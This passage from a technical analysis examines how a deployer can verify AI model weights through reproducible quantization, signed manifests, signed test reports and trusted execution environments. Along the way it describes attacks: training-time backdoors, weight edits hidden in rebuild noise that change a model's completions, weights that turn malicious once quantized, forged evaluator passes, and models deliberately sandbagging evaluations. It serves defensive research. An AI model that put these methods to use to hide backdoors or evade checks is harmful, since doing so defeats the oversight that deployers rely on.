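Cesarano and Monperrus mainly propose splitting the production of a model into steps. Independent parties would recompute the deterministic steps, such as preparing the data and converting the finished weights, and compare hashes. Only training would rely on an attestation of the procedure. Cesarano and Monperrus describe what remains unverified as small, explicit and bounded.

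Training accounts for few of the steps, but it is where a model acquires its behaviour. If an attacker changed the dataset during preparation, recomputing that step would expose the change. If the attacker added examples inside the training cluster, after it had loaded the verified dataset, every recomputed step would still match. Recomputing also can't detect poison that was already in the original data. Investigators can therefore use the proposal to decide where to look, but they can't use it to clear a model whose training environment someone has compromised.

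They also suggest repeating a training run and checking whether the two models are statistically similar. This might reveal a broad change in behaviour, but it would probably miss a back door that responds to one secret phrase, since the models could behave alike on every test that doesn't contain the phrase. For a large model, the repeat would also cost about as much as the original. Finally, they suggest training inside TEEs, which they say don't yet work at the scale of the largest training runs.

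### Signed weights and the weights that run

Alder may not run the signed weights. Many users run a quantized copy, which needs less memory because it stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. A third party usually makes this copy and can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the copy came from the developer's weights.

Cesarano and Monperrus list quantization among the deterministic steps that an outsider can recompute. Liu and Tsai tested whether this is true in practice. They write the quantized file as

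*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *W* is the full-precision weights, *θ* the recipe that sets the format of each part of the model, *C* the calibration data that shows which weights matter most, *M* the other files, and *E* the software and machine that do the conversion. A signature on *W* leaves the other four open.

They examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and could assess 198. None recorded the complete build environment, and only 19 named the release of the quantization software. By their standard, outsiders could verify none of the 198, partly because the format has no field for the build environment. But the original weights and calibration data seemed to be available for up to 148.

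Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four of these repositories, all by the same publisher.

| What the rebuilder used | Files whose weights matched exactly, of 8 |
|---|---|
| The published inputs and the settings named on the model's web page | 1 |
| The same, plus two missing settings, on an Intel-type (x86) processor | 7 |
| The same, plus two missing settings, on an Arm processor | 5 |

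One missing setting was the recipe, because the publisher had changed the standard format for some parts of the model. The other was how the compiler handles a calculation such as *a* × *b* + *c*, which can be rounded after both the multiplication and the addition, or only once at the end. The results occasionally differ in the last digit, which can change the scale used for a whole block of weights.

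The one file that never matched came from an older release, which tailored the software to the publisher's own processor. The two extra failures on Arm were harmless because the files stored zeros differently.

Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute one model's calibration data from the same text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but quantizing with the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of numbers). A rebuilder therefore needs the publisher's original calibration file. Under Cesarano and Monperrus's proposal, then, quantization can be recomputed only if the publisher supplies more than most do now, and calibration may have to rely on an attestation, as training does.

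Alder can't safely accept a rebuild that is only nearly identical. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could hide changes to about 0.2% of one model's weights within the differences that honest rebuilds produce. They also made targeted changes, too small for their statistical checks to detect, that caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

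New files can be made to match exactly. When Liu and Tsai set the compiler to round after both operations, two different types of computer produced identical files in all four formats tested. They checked quality in one of those formats and found no measurable loss. A proposal to make this change in llama.cpp, the software most GGUF users rely on, was still open in September 2026.

They recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would then publish their results in a transparency log. Existing software can package the inputs and reproduce some files exactly, but this system of signed manifests and rebuilders is only a proposal. If it existed, Alder's gate could require a developer's signature on *W*, a signed manifest that links *W* to *Q*, and a matching rebuild of *Q*.

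Other researchers have shown that a malicious developer can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantizes them. Even an exact match can't expose this attack, because correct quantization gives every rebuilder the same harmful file. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt to reproduce such an attack on a small model failed, so it may not be easy, but Alder should still test the quantized model it will run.

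### Requiring a signed test result

Alder can add a signed test report to the gate's conditions. Let *m* be the model directory, *g* the configuration that Alder will run it with, and *v* the report. The gate also has lists of accepted evaluators *V* and accepted tests *T*, where a test includes both its code and its data. It then requires that

signer(*v*) ∈ *V* ∧ weights(*v*) = *H*(*m*) ∧ config(*v*) = *H*(*g*) ∧ test(*v*) ∈ *T* ∧ score(*v*) ≥ the minimum

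Each condition prevents a different substitution.

| What the report must identify | What could pass otherwise |
|---|---|
| The exact weights | A quantized copy, on the strength of the original's result |
| The configuration | A model that passed with an output filter but will run without it |
| The test code and data | An easier test, or a program that always reports a pass |
| The evaluator | A developer's own result in place of an independent one |

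*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with eight billion weights scored 58.9% on a general-knowledge test at 16 bits and 51.4% at four bits. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once, so quantization may not explain the whole gap. Still, a report that named only "Llama 3.1", without specifying which version of the weights was tested, could have overstated the four-bit model's score by more than seven points.

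Alder couldn't get a suitable report from the main commercial services today. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, Google and OpenAI and found that none cryptographically signs its results.

An ordinary signature would also leave Alder dependent on the evaluator's honesty. A bribed evaluator, or an intruder with the evaluator's key, can sign a pass without running the test. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that runs the test inside a TEE. The developer and the evaluator each send their encrypted files to the TEE, so neither sees the other's. The TEE hashes the weights, test code and test data, runs the test in a sandbox, and signs a report that ties the score to those hashes.

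With this design, an evaluator can no longer invent a score but can still supply test code that passes every model. The TEE would accurately attest that this code ran and produced a pass. The gate must therefore accept only the hashes of tests that someone trustworthy has reviewed. Alder may not be able to review the test, because evaluators keep test data secret to stop developers from training on it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the evaluator and a regulator agree on the code and data beforehand. An attacker who can forge the TEE's reports could still forge a pass.

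The prototype is also expensive. Schnabl and colleagues' summary puts its cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, but their price table suggests that this figure is for an ordinary processor without a TEE. Processing 100,000 units of text cost $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. They expect GPUs with built-in TEE support to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't built that version.

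Their design also lets a developer deploy the full-precision model based on a test of its quantized copy, with an attestation that the copy was made from that model. They call the copy's result a valid approximation. That is too loose a standard for a gate, because the two versions scored differently and an attacker can make them behave differently on purpose. Alder should require a test result for the version it deploys.

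An honestly run test of the right weights can still miss a back door if no question contains the secret phrase that triggers it. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research on models that deliberately perform badly in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability.

Because Alder runs the model itself, it can compare the tested weights with the ones its server loads. It couldn't do this with a model that another company hosts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a hosting company that runs the model in a TEE and signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and configuration. The customer would still have to trust the company to set up the TEE correctly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that using a TEE to check that the same weights are used in training, testing and deployment was one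 to four years away, and noted that existing AI chips might not be secure enough for it.
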